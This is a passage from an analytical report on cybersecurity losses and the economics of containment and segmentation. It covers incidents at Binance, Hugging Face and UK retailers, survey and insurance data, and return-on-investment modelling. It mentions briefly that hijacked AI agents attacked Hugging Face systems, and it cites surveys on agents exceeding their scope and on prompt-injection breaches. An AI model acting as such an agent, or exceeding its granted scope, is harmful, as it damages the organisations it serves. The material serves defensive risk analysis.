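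How much a faster cut-off would have saved depends on when the money left. CNA's title suggests that most of it went in the first 20 minutes. If so, even a response within an hour would have come too late to stop most of the loss. But the attackers had been active on C's computer since 17:15, so an alert on an unexpected container could have given Binance almost three hours' warning before the first transfer.

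The final loss is still uncertain. Binance says that it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which would leave roughly $3.5 billion, but it may not recover all of the frozen money. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its own funds. It also suspended deposits and withdrawals. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that Binance had restored withdrawals by 26 November, four weeks after the theft.

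Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and has invited outside companies to audit its security. Its account of the theft is preliminary until independent experts review it.

### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, spring 2025

In April 2025, attackers broke into two British retailers within days of each other. Both times they got in by impersonating someone, a method that has worked on help desks for decades.

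At Marks and Spencer, the attackers ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't use them. The retailer stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. In May 2025 it told investors to expect the attack to reduce operating profit by around £300 million before insurance and other savings, and it later reported receiving £100 million from its insurers.

The Co-op disconnected some of its own systems after finding the intruders. People who said they were the attackers told the BBC that it did so before they could run their ransomware. The disconnection disrupted deliveries and left shelves empty, and it came too late to stop the attackers from copying the personal data of all 6.5 million members. In September 2025, the Co-op reported that the attack had reduced its first-half profit by £80 million and that it expected a reduction of £120 million for the full year.

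Marks and Spencer's expected loss was two and a half times the Co-op's, but its annual sales are also higher, at roughly £14 billion against £11 billion. As a share of sales, Marks and Spencer's loss was about twice the Co-op's, at about 2.1 percent against 1.1 percent.

Early disconnection is a plausible reason for the rest of the gap, because a company can reconnect a healthy server much faster than it can rebuild an encrypted one. But the two companies also differed in other ways:

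- Marks and Spencer sells a lot of clothing online, and those sales stopped. The Co-op mainly sells food in shops, which could stay open.
- The Co-op had a warning. Marks and Spencer had already announced its own incident when the Co-op shut down its systems.
- The attackers may have made less progress at the Co-op by the time it found them. In that case, some of the credit belongs to early detection.
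- The £300 million was an early forecast for one company's financial year, while the Co-op's £120 million combined a measured half-year loss with a forecast for the rest of another.

Two companies are too few to separate these causes. The comparison also doesn't show what the Co-op would have lost if it had disconnected nothing, which a manager would want to know when deciding whether to disconnect. Some of the £120 million did come from the disconnection itself, so disconnecting early can be expensive, and a company that hesitates for that reason has a legitimate concern.

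### What the public record leaves out

A well-documented incident can prove that an attack route exists and show which barrier failed. It can also answer narrow questions about cause, as Okta's logs do for the stolen Drift token. But a company can't use public incidents to estimate how often attacks succeed or how much a control reduces losses on average, because they aren't a random sample of all incidents.

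The largest gap in the record is the compromises that companies contain and never mention. A company may have to tell its customers that someone stole their data, but it usually has little reason to announce that a hijacked agent tried and failed to read the billing database.

Suppose 100 companies with strong internal barriers and 100 without them each suffer one compromise. The companies with barriers contain 90 of their compromises, and the others contain 60. Suppose also that 90 percent of the compromises that spread become public, but only 5 percent of the contained ones do. These figures are invented.

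| | With barriers | Without barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises contained | 90 | 60 |
| Contained and public | 4.5 | 3 |
| Spread and public | 9 | 36 |
| Share of public cases that were contained | 33% | 8% |

Someone who reads only the public cases would think that the barriers fail twice as often as they hold, when they actually hold nine times out of ten. The public cases do include four times as many failures without barriers as with them, which correctly suggests that barriers help. But this comparison is reliable only because the two groups are the same size. If 180 of the 200 companies had barriers, the public record would contain about 16 failures with barriers and 7 without, and the barriers would look harmful. Interpreting a list of incidents requires knowing how many companies with each control were attacked, and the list doesn't include that.

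Binance is a rare source of information about the missing cases. Muncaster reports that the exchange said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before the theft came to light. If each was a separate and serious attempt, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98 percent. The company has an interest in reporting a high count, and some of the 57 may have been only suspicious job applications. Still, without the theft, outsiders would have had much less reason to hear about any of them. Even a high success rate offers little protection when a single failure can cost billions.

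Some incidents may never reach even the company's own records. The Jerusalem Post quotes Segal as saying that an engineer who runs malware during a job interview has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report.

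Published accounts can also favour successes. Okta had a commercial reason to announce that its controls had worked, while a company whose address restriction failed would have less reason to publish that detail, even if it disclosed the breach. Okta's claim is credible because it describes specific log entries, but the comparison could be missing companies that had the same control and a worse result.

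Early accounts are often wrong too. At first, Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack, and many outlets described a single agent working over a weekend. According to Breached.company, four later accounts established that there was more than one agent and that the activity wasn't confined to the weekend. One came from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which investigated on site without payment. Few incidents have accounts from the attacking agents' operator, the victim and independent investigators, and most conclusions about Binance still depend on Binance's own report.

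Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because after any theft investigators can find a missing control that would have stopped it, such as a limit on the signing service. Other exchanges may lack the same limit and have never had a theft, and some that have it may have lost money another way. Investigating one theft therefore identifies a sensible repair but doesn't measure how much risk the repair removes.

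### The cases side by side

The companies measured their times from different starting points, so the times below aren't a ranking of how well they responded. Okta has its own row because it faced the same theft as the other Drift customers.

| Case | Entry point | What the attacker reached | Boundary that failed or held | Time to containment | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | 41 workers, several clusters, credentials, five customer datasets and four code repositories | Separation between workers and clusters failed; published packages were clean | About 2.5 days | Exposed data and credentials; no dollar figure given |
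| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment | Data of more than 700 organisations | Token checks failed to stop the thieves; Salesloft's main platform reportedly held | 12 days from the first data theft, about five months from the first entry | Exposed data and keys; no total in dollars |
| Okta | Stolen Drift token | Nothing, according to Okta | Address restriction held | Blocked on arrival | None reported |
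| Binance | Fake job assignment on an engineer's computer | Two more engineers' computers and the signing service | Limits on deployment and signing failed; no sign of stolen private keys | About 4 hours from the first transfer, over a month from the September infection to the theft | About $6.3 billion taken, of which about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted |
| Marks and Spencer | Impersonation | Internal systems and customer data | Internal barriers failed to stop ransomware | After the ransomware ran | About £300 million in expected lost profit, before £100 million from insurers |
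| Co-op | Impersonation | Internal systems and the data of 6.5 million members | Early disconnection reportedly stopped the ransomware, but not the data theft | Before the ransomware ran | About £120 million in expected lost profit |

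## What survey, insurance and modelling data say about losses

A company can't work out an average loss from public incidents, because nobody knows how many quieter ones never become public. Surveys and insurance records cover far more companies, and four studies have figures relevant to containment. IBM's annual study (2026) covers the cost of data breaches. Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) covers how quickly companies contain ransomware. In Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan estimates how many past incidents zero trust might have prevented. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) is a survey about AI agents.

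What these figures mean depends on whom the researchers counted, how they measured loss, what they compared and who paid.

| Study | Who was counted | Measure of loss | Comparison | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a data breach | Estimates from interviews | Breached organisations with and without a given feature | IBM, which sells security products |
| Akamai | 1,200 security and technology leaders | Their own accounts of containment | Users and non-users of microsegmentation | Akamai, which sells segmentation |
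| Zscaler | Hundreds of thousands of reported incidents | Marsh McLennan's estimates of yearly losses | None, only a judgement of what zero trust might have stopped | Zscaler, which sells zero trust products |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Whether a loss occurred, with no amounts | None | Token Security, which sells security for AI agents |

### The average breach

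The average breach in IBM's 2026 report cost $4.99 million, 12 percent more than the year before and the most in the report's 21 editions. The report covers breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the interviews. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the average as $6 million, but that is roughly the figure for breaches in which the attacker used AI.

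The breach costs in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) are estimates from people familiar with each breach, not figures from company accounts. These people estimate the costs of detecting the breach, notifying those affected, responding afterwards and losing business by marking a position on a number line instead of giving an exact amount. Lost business is probably the hardest to estimate, because it includes customers the company never gained. Lost business and detection together made up 63 percent of the total in 2026, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

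The sample leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2026 the breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, so the Co-op breach, with 6.5 million members, would have been far too large to include. At the invented company with the support agent, the theft of all 200,000 customer records would also be too large, and the theft of 2,000 would be too small.

Every organisation in the sample had a breach. The study can therefore suggest what a breach costs, but not how likely one is.

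### Breaches of AI systems

In the 2026 study, 21 percent of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, up from 13 percent in 2025. Of those reporting a breach, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for their AI. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives role-based permissions and multi-factor login as examples of such controls. Across the whole sample, 40 percent used access controls on AI models and data.

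Combining these figures gives only a tentative comparison. Of the 602 organisations, about 126 had a breach of their AI, and about 10 of those had proper controls. If 241 of the 602 (40 percent) had such controls, then about 4 percent of organisations with controls had a breach of their AI, compared with about 32 percent of those without.

The two questions differ, so the ratio of nearly eight to one is less remarkable than it looks. One was only whether the organisation used any access controls, while the other was whether its controls were "proper". A manager whose AI system has just been breached has an obvious reason to answer no to the second. The figures are consistent with access controls helping, but they don't measure how much.

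Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for other incidents. These figures give the overall average of $4.99 million only if about 46 percent of the breaches involved AI. The AI category must therefore be much wider than the 21 percent of organisations whose models or applications attackers breached. This category may include breaches involving AI tools that employees used without approval, which 43 percent of organisations reported.

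Prompt injection is the category closest to a hijacked agent, and those incidents cost an average of $5.89 million. But the category can also include attacks on chatbots that have no tools, and the number of cases may be very small. In the 2025 edition, 17 percent of the organisations with an AI breach reported prompt injection, which is about 13 organisations. With 13 cases, one breach that cost $13 million more would raise the average by $1 million.

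### The value of fast containment

Organisations that identified and contained a breach within 200 days had average costs of $4.32 million, 24 percent less than the $5.65 million average for slower organisations, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, on the grounds that both groups had the same kind of breach in the same industries.

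In IBM's data, some of the $1.33 million difference in cost between fast and slow containment probably reflects how bad the breach was to begin with. A breach that reaches many systems takes longer to investigate and costs more, however good the response team is. In the same data, breaches of data stored across several environments took an average of 256 days and cost $5.39 million, while breaches of data on an organisation's own premises cost $4.56 million.

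The difference in cost between the fast and slow groups is a correlation, because the groups differ in other ways that affect cost and the researchers didn't adjust for them. IBM's 2025 report acknowledges that it omitted variables, and that nobody can determine how much of the results they explain. It also describes its sample as non-statistical, so margins of error don't apply, and as biased towards organisations with more mature security.

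Breach duration is also measured in days, while minutes matter when an agent is compromised. The average breach in 2026 lasted 247 days, including 183 before anyone identified it. If the support agent's company cut its response time from 44 minutes to 9, the change would not be visible in that average.

IBM also publishes the cost differences associated with individual security measures. The 2025 edition lists 21 measures linked to lower costs, with differences ranging from $227,192 for building security into software development to $110,772 for board oversight. These differences overlap and shouldn't be added together, because well-run companies tend to have many of the measures at once, so the figure for each one includes some of the effect of the others. Adding all 21 gives $3.77 million, an implausible 85 percent of that year's average breach cost of $4.44 million.

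Neither zero trust nor segmentation is among the 30 factors in the 2025 edition. The closest factor is identity and access management, which in 2026 coincided with costs $225,622 below average. Emerging Europe rightly treats this as an association, not a return on investment.

The 2022 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* compared organisations with and without zero trust. IBM's *What's new in the 2022 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2022) describes average savings of about $1 million with zero trust, and about $1.5 million for mature deployments. Pomerium's *Highlights from IBM’s Cost of a Data Breach 2022* gives the average breach cost as $4.15 million with zero trust and $5.10 million without, a difference of 18.6 percent.

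Zero trust vendors may quote a slightly higher number. Zscaler's *Zero Trust is Reshaping Cyber Insurance by Reducing Risk* puts the saving at 20.5 percent and attributes it to IBM's 2024 report. That figure matches the 2022 averages if you divide the difference between the costs with and without zero trust by their midpoint instead of by the cost without it. A company that uses the figure today may therefore be relying on data about breaches from before AI agents were common.

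### Akamai's segmentation survey

Phronesis Partners surveyed 1,200 security and technology leaders for Akamai in 2025. Of these, 92 percent said their organisations used basic network segmentation, but only 35 percent had microsegmentation. Organisations with microsegmentation contained ransomware 21.4 percent faster on average, and those with more than $1 billion in revenue contained it 32.6 percent faster.

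Akamai doesn't give the hours or days behind these percentages, so a third less time could mean a saving of 20 minutes or a week. The answers are also self-reported, and security chiefs who persuaded their boards to pay for microsegmentation have a reason to remember it working well.

The satisfaction figures suggest that respondents were partly describing good security in general. Among those with microsegmentation, 81 percent were satisfied with their ability to limit an attack's spread, compared with 71 percent of those without it. The gap was 12 points for both identity-based segmentation and cloud segmentation. If microsegmentation itself made the difference, its gap would probably be the largest. However, satisfaction is a loose measure, and many organisations probably use more than one of these methods.

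The organisations with microsegmentation in Akamai's data also differ in other ways. Most have more than 5,000 employees and over $1 billion in revenue. Organisations with a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, are more likely to apply microsegmentation to their applications (46 percent, compared with 31 percent of those without one). Such a team would speed up containment even on a network with no internal barriers.

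### How money can look like segmentation

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 200 companies each have one breach, and segmentation reduces the loss by 10 percent at any company that has it. Well-funded companies lose half as much as poorly funded ones because they have better monitoring and backups. They are also more likely to have bought segmentation.

| | With segmentation | Without segmentation | Difference |
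|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded companies | 80 companies, average loss $2.7 million | 20 companies, average loss $3.0 million | 10% |
| Poorly funded companies | 20 companies, average loss $5.4 million | 80 companies, average loss $6.0 million | 10% |
| All companies | 100 companies, average loss $3.24 million | 100 companies, average loss $5.4 million | 40% |

A survey that reported only the last row would make segmentation look four times as effective as it is, even with honest answers and correct arithmetic. Statisticians call this confounding. The budget is the confounder because it affects both the decision to buy segmentation and the size of the loss.

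Researchers can correct for a confounder they have recorded by comparing companies that are similar on it. Akamai partly does this by reporting large companies separately, but two companies with revenue above $1 billion can still have very different security teams.

Confounding can also make segmentation look worse than it is. A bank may segment its network because it has more to lose, and still lose more than a small shop when an attacker gets in. Bias probably makes segmentation look better than it is in Akamai's result, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

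### What insurers reward

In Akamai's survey, 75 percent of respondents said insurers assess segmentation when deciding whether to offer cover. Thirty percent said segmentation was a formal requirement, and 60 percent said they had received a lower premium because of it.

These answers come from the insurers' customers, who may not know whether their premiums fell because of segmentation or because insurers were competing for business. Akamai doesn't say how large the reductions were. Since only 35 percent of respondents had microsegmentation, at least some of the 60 percent must have received their discount for a simpler kind of segmentation.

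Even a real discount is indirect evidence that segmentation reduces losses. It shows that an insurer expects segmented companies to cost it less, perhaps because segmentation is a sign of a careful customer. The insurer can profit from that sign even if segmentation itself does not reduce losses, but a company that buys segmentation needs it to reduce them. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, also links the speed and scale of recovery to segmentation, backups and incident response, but this is expert judgement without a measured effect.

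### Incidents that zero trust might have prevented

In a study for Zscaler, Marsh McLennan searched descriptions of incidents reported between January 2017 and October 2023. The researchers looked for keywords associated with attacks they expected zero trust to stop, and for keywords associated with attacks they expected it not to stop. They used a strict set of keywords to get a lower bound and a generous set to get an upper bound.

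Zscaler's white paper gives an upper bound of 31 percent for the share of incidents that zero trust could have prevented. Another 23 percent were attacks that zero trust wouldn't have prevented, and 46 percent had too little detail to classify. The paper doesn't give the lower bound, which would have shown how much the result depends on the choice of words.

A keyword match is much weaker evidence than a reconstruction of the attack. The study counted attacks by some of the larger ransomware gangs as potentially preventable because these gangs often use techniques that zero trust is meant to counter. The white paper doesn't describe any check of whether the victims already had zero trust. If a victim did, the study could have counted an attack that zero trust failed to stop as one that it might have prevented.

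The 31 percent is therefore an upper limit, not a measured effect. It would be reached only if every company had installed zero trust properly and zero trust had stopped every matching attack. If zero trust had stopped half of those attacks, the figure would be about 16 percent. The limit applies only to incidents with usable descriptions, since some of the unclassified 46 percent may also have been preventable.

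Marsh McLennan then multiplied the 31 percent by its estimates of total losses. Insured losses in the United States are about $7.5 billion a year, so the possible saving is $2.3 billion. For worldwide economic losses of $1.5 trillion, it is $465 billion. This calculation is valid only if the preventable incidents cost as much on average as the others. In many kinds of insurance, a few very large losses make up much of the total, so the real saving could be well above or below 31 percent.

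The share of incidents that were potentially preventable also varies widely with company size. In 2023, it was up to 60 percent at companies with revenue above $100 billion and negligible at companies with revenue below $50 million. Large companies may really have more to gain, since they have bigger networks for an attacker to move through. But their incidents also tend to get more press coverage, and a keyword search is more likely to find a match in a longer description.

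Zscaler's publicity overstates the findings of its white paper. *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims* (2025) applies the 60 percent figure to companies with revenue above $1 billion, a far larger group than the one in the white paper. A later Zscaler blog post restates "up to 31%" as the claim that zero trust "prevents one third of cyber events", although the white paper did not test whether zero trust prevented any events.

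The broker, Marsh, sells studies like this. Its *Cyber data, analytics, and modelling center of excellence* offers technology companies a custom model of how much risk their product reduces, along with a public report. A vendor would have little reason to publish a disappointing result, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

### The survey of AI agents

The Cloud Security Alliance ran an online survey in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. In the year before the survey, 82 percent of respondents had discovered AI agents they didn't know about, and 65 percent had experienced at least one agent-related incident.

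The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement (2026) adds that 35 percent reported financial losses. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* (2026) clarifies that this is 35 percent of those who had an incident. About 23 percent of all respondents ($0.65 \times 0.35$), or roughly 95 people, therefore reported a financial loss. The published findings don't include the amounts lost.

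In the survey, 82 percent of enterprises reported finding agents during the year that they had not known about. The announcement's headline is that they "have" unknown agents, but they knew about these agents once they had found them. The result is still worrying because 68 percent were highly confident that they could see all their agents, so many of the confident respondents must have found agents they had missed.

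The published summaries don't define "incident", so it is less clear what the respondents meant by it. The term could cover either a hijacked agent that leaked customer data or an agent that deleted the wrong file with no attacker involved. No respondent reported an incident without material business impact, which is odd because companies deal with minor security incidents all the time. Respondents may have counted only events that did some harm, or the answer choices may have influenced them.

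Two other Cloud Security Alliance surveys produced lower numbers. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the security company Zenity commissioned, found that 47 percent of those surveyed had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), which the security company Anjuna commissioned, found that 20 percent of respondents in finance knew of an AI security incident and another 21 percent weren't sure.

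If the 418 respondents had been chosen at random, the 65 percent figure would have a margin of error of only about 5 points either way. The surveys' results more likely differ because of the wording and who chose to answer. The share of companies that have had an agent compromised could be well below all three figures, since none is limited to compromises.

In the alliance's survey, 11 percent of respondents said that their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when the agent exceeds its scope, 38 percent said that it requires a person's approval and 24 percent said that it requires only a log entry. The published summaries don't show whether the organisations that block such actions had fewer losses, but the alliance may have the data to check. That comparison could still be confounded, but it would be more useful because it would concern agents and a specific control.

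### Insurance claims

Insurers know what they paid, so claims avoid some of the guesswork in surveys. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* paired claims with hundreds of questions that companies answered about their own security. The questionnaires focus on 12 areas of control, and the claims come from the firm's US business, according to Guy Carpenter (2023), a Marsh McLennan company.

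The analysts gave each control a "signal strength" based on how closely it correlated with a lower likelihood of an incident. This is more informative than asking people whether a control worked, because it compares companies that had incidents with companies that didn't. But segmentation mainly reduces the loss after an attacker gets in, and a study of whether incidents happen mostly doesn't measure that reduction.

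Marsh McLennan's *Measuring cyber resilience* compared the incidents and claims of 365,000 companies with their BitSight security ratings and found that companies with poor ratings had more incidents. The ratings don't depend on what companies say about themselves, but an outside rating is unlikely to reveal much about the barriers between a company's internal systems.

None of these surveys or insurance analyses isolates the effect of segmentation on losses from compromised AI agents. IBM's comes closest because it covers both the cost of AI breaches and the access controls around the AI. But access controls aren't the same as segmentation, and only about 10 of the organisations with an AI breach had proper ones, which is too few to give a reliable estimate of how much the controls saved.

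### A study that could answer the question

Insurers could produce much better evidence from records they already have in part. They could compare losses after a breach at companies with strong internal barriers and at companies without them.

1. Test segmentation before any loss. When a policy starts, the insurer has someone try a sample of forbidden connections and records which ones fail. This avoids both self-report and hindsight.
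2. Record every known entry during the policy, including those too cheap to lead to a claim.
3. Match each segmented company with a similar one that isn't segmented. They should have the same industry and comparable revenue, security staff, backups and monitoring, and the attacker should have got in by a similar route.
4. Compare the losses after entry, along with the number of systems the attacker reached. If segmentation works, both should be lower.

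The second step is easy to neglect because insurers normally hear about a loss only when it exceeds the deductible, the part that the customer pays. Suppose attackers enter ten segmented companies and ten unsegmented ones. An intrusion costs $50,000 if it is contained and $5 million if it spreads. The segmented companies contain eight of their ten intrusions, and the unsegmented companies contain four. With a deductible of $100,000, the insurer receives two claims from the first group and six from the second, each for a $5 million loss.

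Across all entries, the segmented companies lost an average of $1.04 million and the others $3.02 million, so segmentation cut the average loss by about two thirds. Comparing only the average size of the claims would suggest that segmentation makes no difference.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as an unusually careful head of security. To address this, an insurer could offer to pay for segmentation at a random selection of the customers who want it, then compare them with those still waiting. This would be expensive, but it would separate the effect of segmentation from the effect of being the kind of company that buys it.

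Either version needs many cases because losses vary so much. Suppose the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, so that losses seven times above or below the median are common. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of 30 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{(\ln 0.7)^2} \approx 493$$

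entries in each group. Good matching would lower that number.

The difficulty is greater for agents. If a compromised agent is involved in 2 percent of entries, insurers would have to collect about 49,000 entries to find the 986 they need. They would probably have to pool their data and agree on what to record about each agent, including which credentials it had and whether the attacker hijacked it or stole its token. That last distinction matters because network barriers may work only against hijacking.

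## Working out the cost and the return

Until someone runs such a study, a company has to use its own estimates to decide how much to spend on containment. The costs are easier to estimate than the losses because many of the costs appear on invoices or timesheets.

### What the barriers cost

Two detailed published estimates of the cost of segmentation differ widely. Akamai paid the research firm Forrester (2024) to study its segmentation product. Forrester interviewed five customers, whose names Akamai supplied, and combined their answers into an imaginary company with $1 billion in revenue and 5,000 protected workloads. The other estimate comes from a proposed US rule for healthcare organisations, the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assumes in the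 rule that each organisation would need an average of 4.5 hours to set up segmentation.

The table lists the costs in roughly the order they arise. The last column gives invented yearly costs for the support agent, with one-off costs spread over three years.

| Cost | Forrester, paid for by Akamai | HHS | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No separate figure | Hard to quantify | $15,000 |
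| Licences | $960,000 a year ($192 per workload) | No figure | $60,000 |
| Writing rules and setting up | 4,160 hours ($324,000) and $150,000 for outside help | 4.5 hours ($540) | $40,000 |
| Testing | No separate figure | 3 hours a year ($360) | $25,000 |
| Upkeep | Two full-time staff ($324,000 a year) | Minimal | $80,000 |
| Slower agent | No figure | No figure | $1,000 |
| Blocked legitimate work | No figure | No figure | $9,000 |
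| Outages caused by wrong rules | No figure | No figure | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $250,000 |

HHS's figure of 4.5 hours is an average across 1.8 million organisations, many of them small practices, and HHS believes most large ones already have some segmentation. Even so, that leaves little time to draft rules, simulate them and fix the mistakes. Forrester's interviewees said setting policies could take up to a year, and some were still doing it. A vendor has no reason to exaggerate the cost of its own product, so for a company of that size, Forrester's figures are more likely to be too low than too high. HHS bases its numbers on expert judgement and asks readers for better data. The rule also isn't final, and the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) says it has been delayed to July 2027 or later.

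The three costs without published figures are easy to overlook because they don't appear on any invoice. The support agent handles 500 tickets a day, or 182,500 a year. If incorrect rules block 1 percent of them and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each blocked ticket, the company pays about $9,000 a year. If the rules block 13.4 percent, which is how much task success the strongest models lost under CaMeL, the company pays about $122,000 a year.

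Outages can cost more than either. Forrester's imaginary company has revenue of $320,513 an hour and a 12 percent margin, so a wrong rule that stopped all its sales for four hours would cost it about $154,000 in profit, which is more than the outside help would cost.

### Expected annual loss

Expected annual loss is the yearly probability of a compromise, $p$, multiplied by the average loss when one happens, $L$. Patching and stronger authentication mainly lower $p$, while segmentation mainly lowers $L$. Patching and authentication do little to stop strangers from hijacking an agent with a ticket. The closest equivalent for that kind of attack is a filter for malicious text.

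The company's map put the worst case for the support agent at $10.2 million without boundaries and $0.24 million with them. Suppose the chance of a compromise is 5 percent a year. Without boundaries, the expected annual loss is

$$0.05 \times \$10.2\text{ million} = \$510{,}000.$$

Boundaries sometimes fail, because someone left a connection open or the attacker found a way around. If they fail in 20 percent of compromises, and a failure exposes everything, the expected annual loss with boundaries is

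$$0.05 \times (0.8 \times \$0.24\text{ million} + 0.2 \times \$10.2\text{ million}) \approx \$112{,}000.$$

The boundaries therefore save about $398,000 a year. After their cost of $250,000, the net gain is about $148,000. Return on security investment expresses this as a share of the cost:

$$\text{ROSI} = \frac{\text{reduction in expected annual loss} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}} \approx 59\%.$$

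Of the remaining $112,000, about $102,000 comes from compromises in which the boundaries fail. Reducing the loss from a contained compromise from $0.24 million to zero would save less than $10,000 a year, while lowering the failure rate from 20 to 10 percent would save about $50,000. Once the boundaries are in place, the company should probably fund testing next.

### Returns in vendors' studies

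Forrester's study puts the return on Akamai's product at 152 percent over three years, with benefits of $9.66 million and costs of $3.84 million. Illumio (2023), another segmentation vendor, announced that a Forrester study of its product put the return at 111 percent.

In the Akamai study, avoided downtime from breaches accounts for $4.1 million of the benefits, which barely covers the costs. Most of the other benefits come from savings on staff time and old equipment. A company with no spare firewalls to retire shouldn't expect the same return.

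The downtime figure also rests on strong assumptions. Forrester multiplies 2.5 breaches a year by a 30 percent risk and assumes that each breach stops all revenue for 120 hours. It treats a 50 to 70 percent reduction in "attack surface" as an equal reduction in lost revenue, then takes 20 percent off the result for uncertainty. The hourly revenue figure implies that the business earns money for only 3,120 hours a year. If the 120 hours are five full days and nights, the calculation overstates the lost revenue nearly threefold.

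### Where the measure breaks even

Nobody has measured the 5 percent or the 20 percent for agents like this one. The company can instead ask how wrong each figure could be before the boundaries stop paying for themselves. If $f$ is the share of compromises in which they fail, the yearly net gain in millions of dollars is

$$9.96\,p\,(1-f) - 0.25.$$

At $p = 5\%$, the boundaries break even when $f$ is just under 50 percent, so they can fail in almost half of all compromises and still pay for themselves. If $f$ stays at 20 percent, they break even when $p$ is about 3.1 percent, or one compromise every 32 years.

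| Yearly chance of compromise | Boundaries fail 10% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$71,000 | −$91,000 | −$150,000 |
| 5% | $198,000 | $148,000 | −$1,000 |
| 10% | $646,000 | $547,000 | $248,000 |

The decision depends more on $p$ than on $f$, but the company can test only $f$, because drills don't show how often attackers will get in. If the true failure rate were 50 percent, five independent drills would all succeed only about 3 percent of the time. Five clean drills are therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below the break-even point, provided the drills resemble real attacks.

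HHS also resorted to a break-even calculation. It expects the whole rule, which includes segmentation, to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. HHS calculates that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 percent, or if it reduced the cost per affected person by the same percentages ($35 to $82). The calculation is not evidence that the rule would achieve either reduction.

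### Ranges instead of single figures

Suppose the company gives the middle value of each range in the table a weight of 50 percent and the outer values 25 percent each. The average chance of compromise is then 5.5 percent and the average failure rate is 25 percent. If the two are independent, the expected net gain is about $161,000, slightly more than before. A manager who saw only this expected gain would be much too confident, because the combinations that lose money have a total weight of 37.5 percent.

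FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method for building such ranges. Jack Jones developed it, and the Open Group, a standards body, publishes a version. FAIR splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Frequency depends on how often attackers try and what share of those attempts succeed. For example, 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 400 chance of success, give 0.05 compromises a year. The size of a loss includes direct costs, such as investigators and lost work, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers.

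People who know each part of the calculation estimate a range for it. These ranges are still guesses, but comparing them can show, for example, a security chief and a finance director that they agree about the cost of a lawsuit but disagree about the number of attacks.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by playing out many imaginary years. For the support agent, each year would go like this:

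1. Draw a chance of compromise from its range, then draw at random whether a compromise happens.
2. If it does, draw the loss without boundaries.
3. Draw a failure rate, then whether the boundaries hold. If they do, replace the loss with a much smaller one.
4. Record the loss with and without boundaries, and subtract the cost of the boundaries from the difference.

The simulation uses the same attack with and without the boundaries, because otherwise luck could make them look useless or far more effective than they are. After simulating thousands of years, the company can calculate the average yearly loss and the share of years with a loss above any given amount.

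The simulation needs to cover many years because rare events account for most of the average loss. With the original single figures, 95 percent of years have no loss, 4 percent have a loss of $0.24 million and 1 percent have a loss of $10.2 million. The $10.2 million losses make up 91 percent of the expected loss. A simulation of only 100 years has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and would then put the expected loss at around $10,000 instead of $112,000. With 10,000 years, the typical error is about 9 percent.

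Losses also vary between compromises, and the large ones pull up the average. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that an uncontained compromise would cost between $1 million and $25 million, and that losses follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. The median loss is then $5 million, but the average is $8.1 million, and the largest 10 percent of losses make up 38 percent of the total. Using the median would understate the expected loss by more than a third.

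Using the worst-case loss of $10.2 million for every uncontained compromise has the opposite effect, overstating the net gain from the boundaries. With an average loss of $8.1 million, the net gain falls from $148,000 to about $63,000.

Compromises may also come in clusters, as when one injection works on several copies of an agent. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds clustering to an older economic model. A simulation can do something similar by temporarily raising the chance of another compromise after each one.

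### The Gordon–Loeb model

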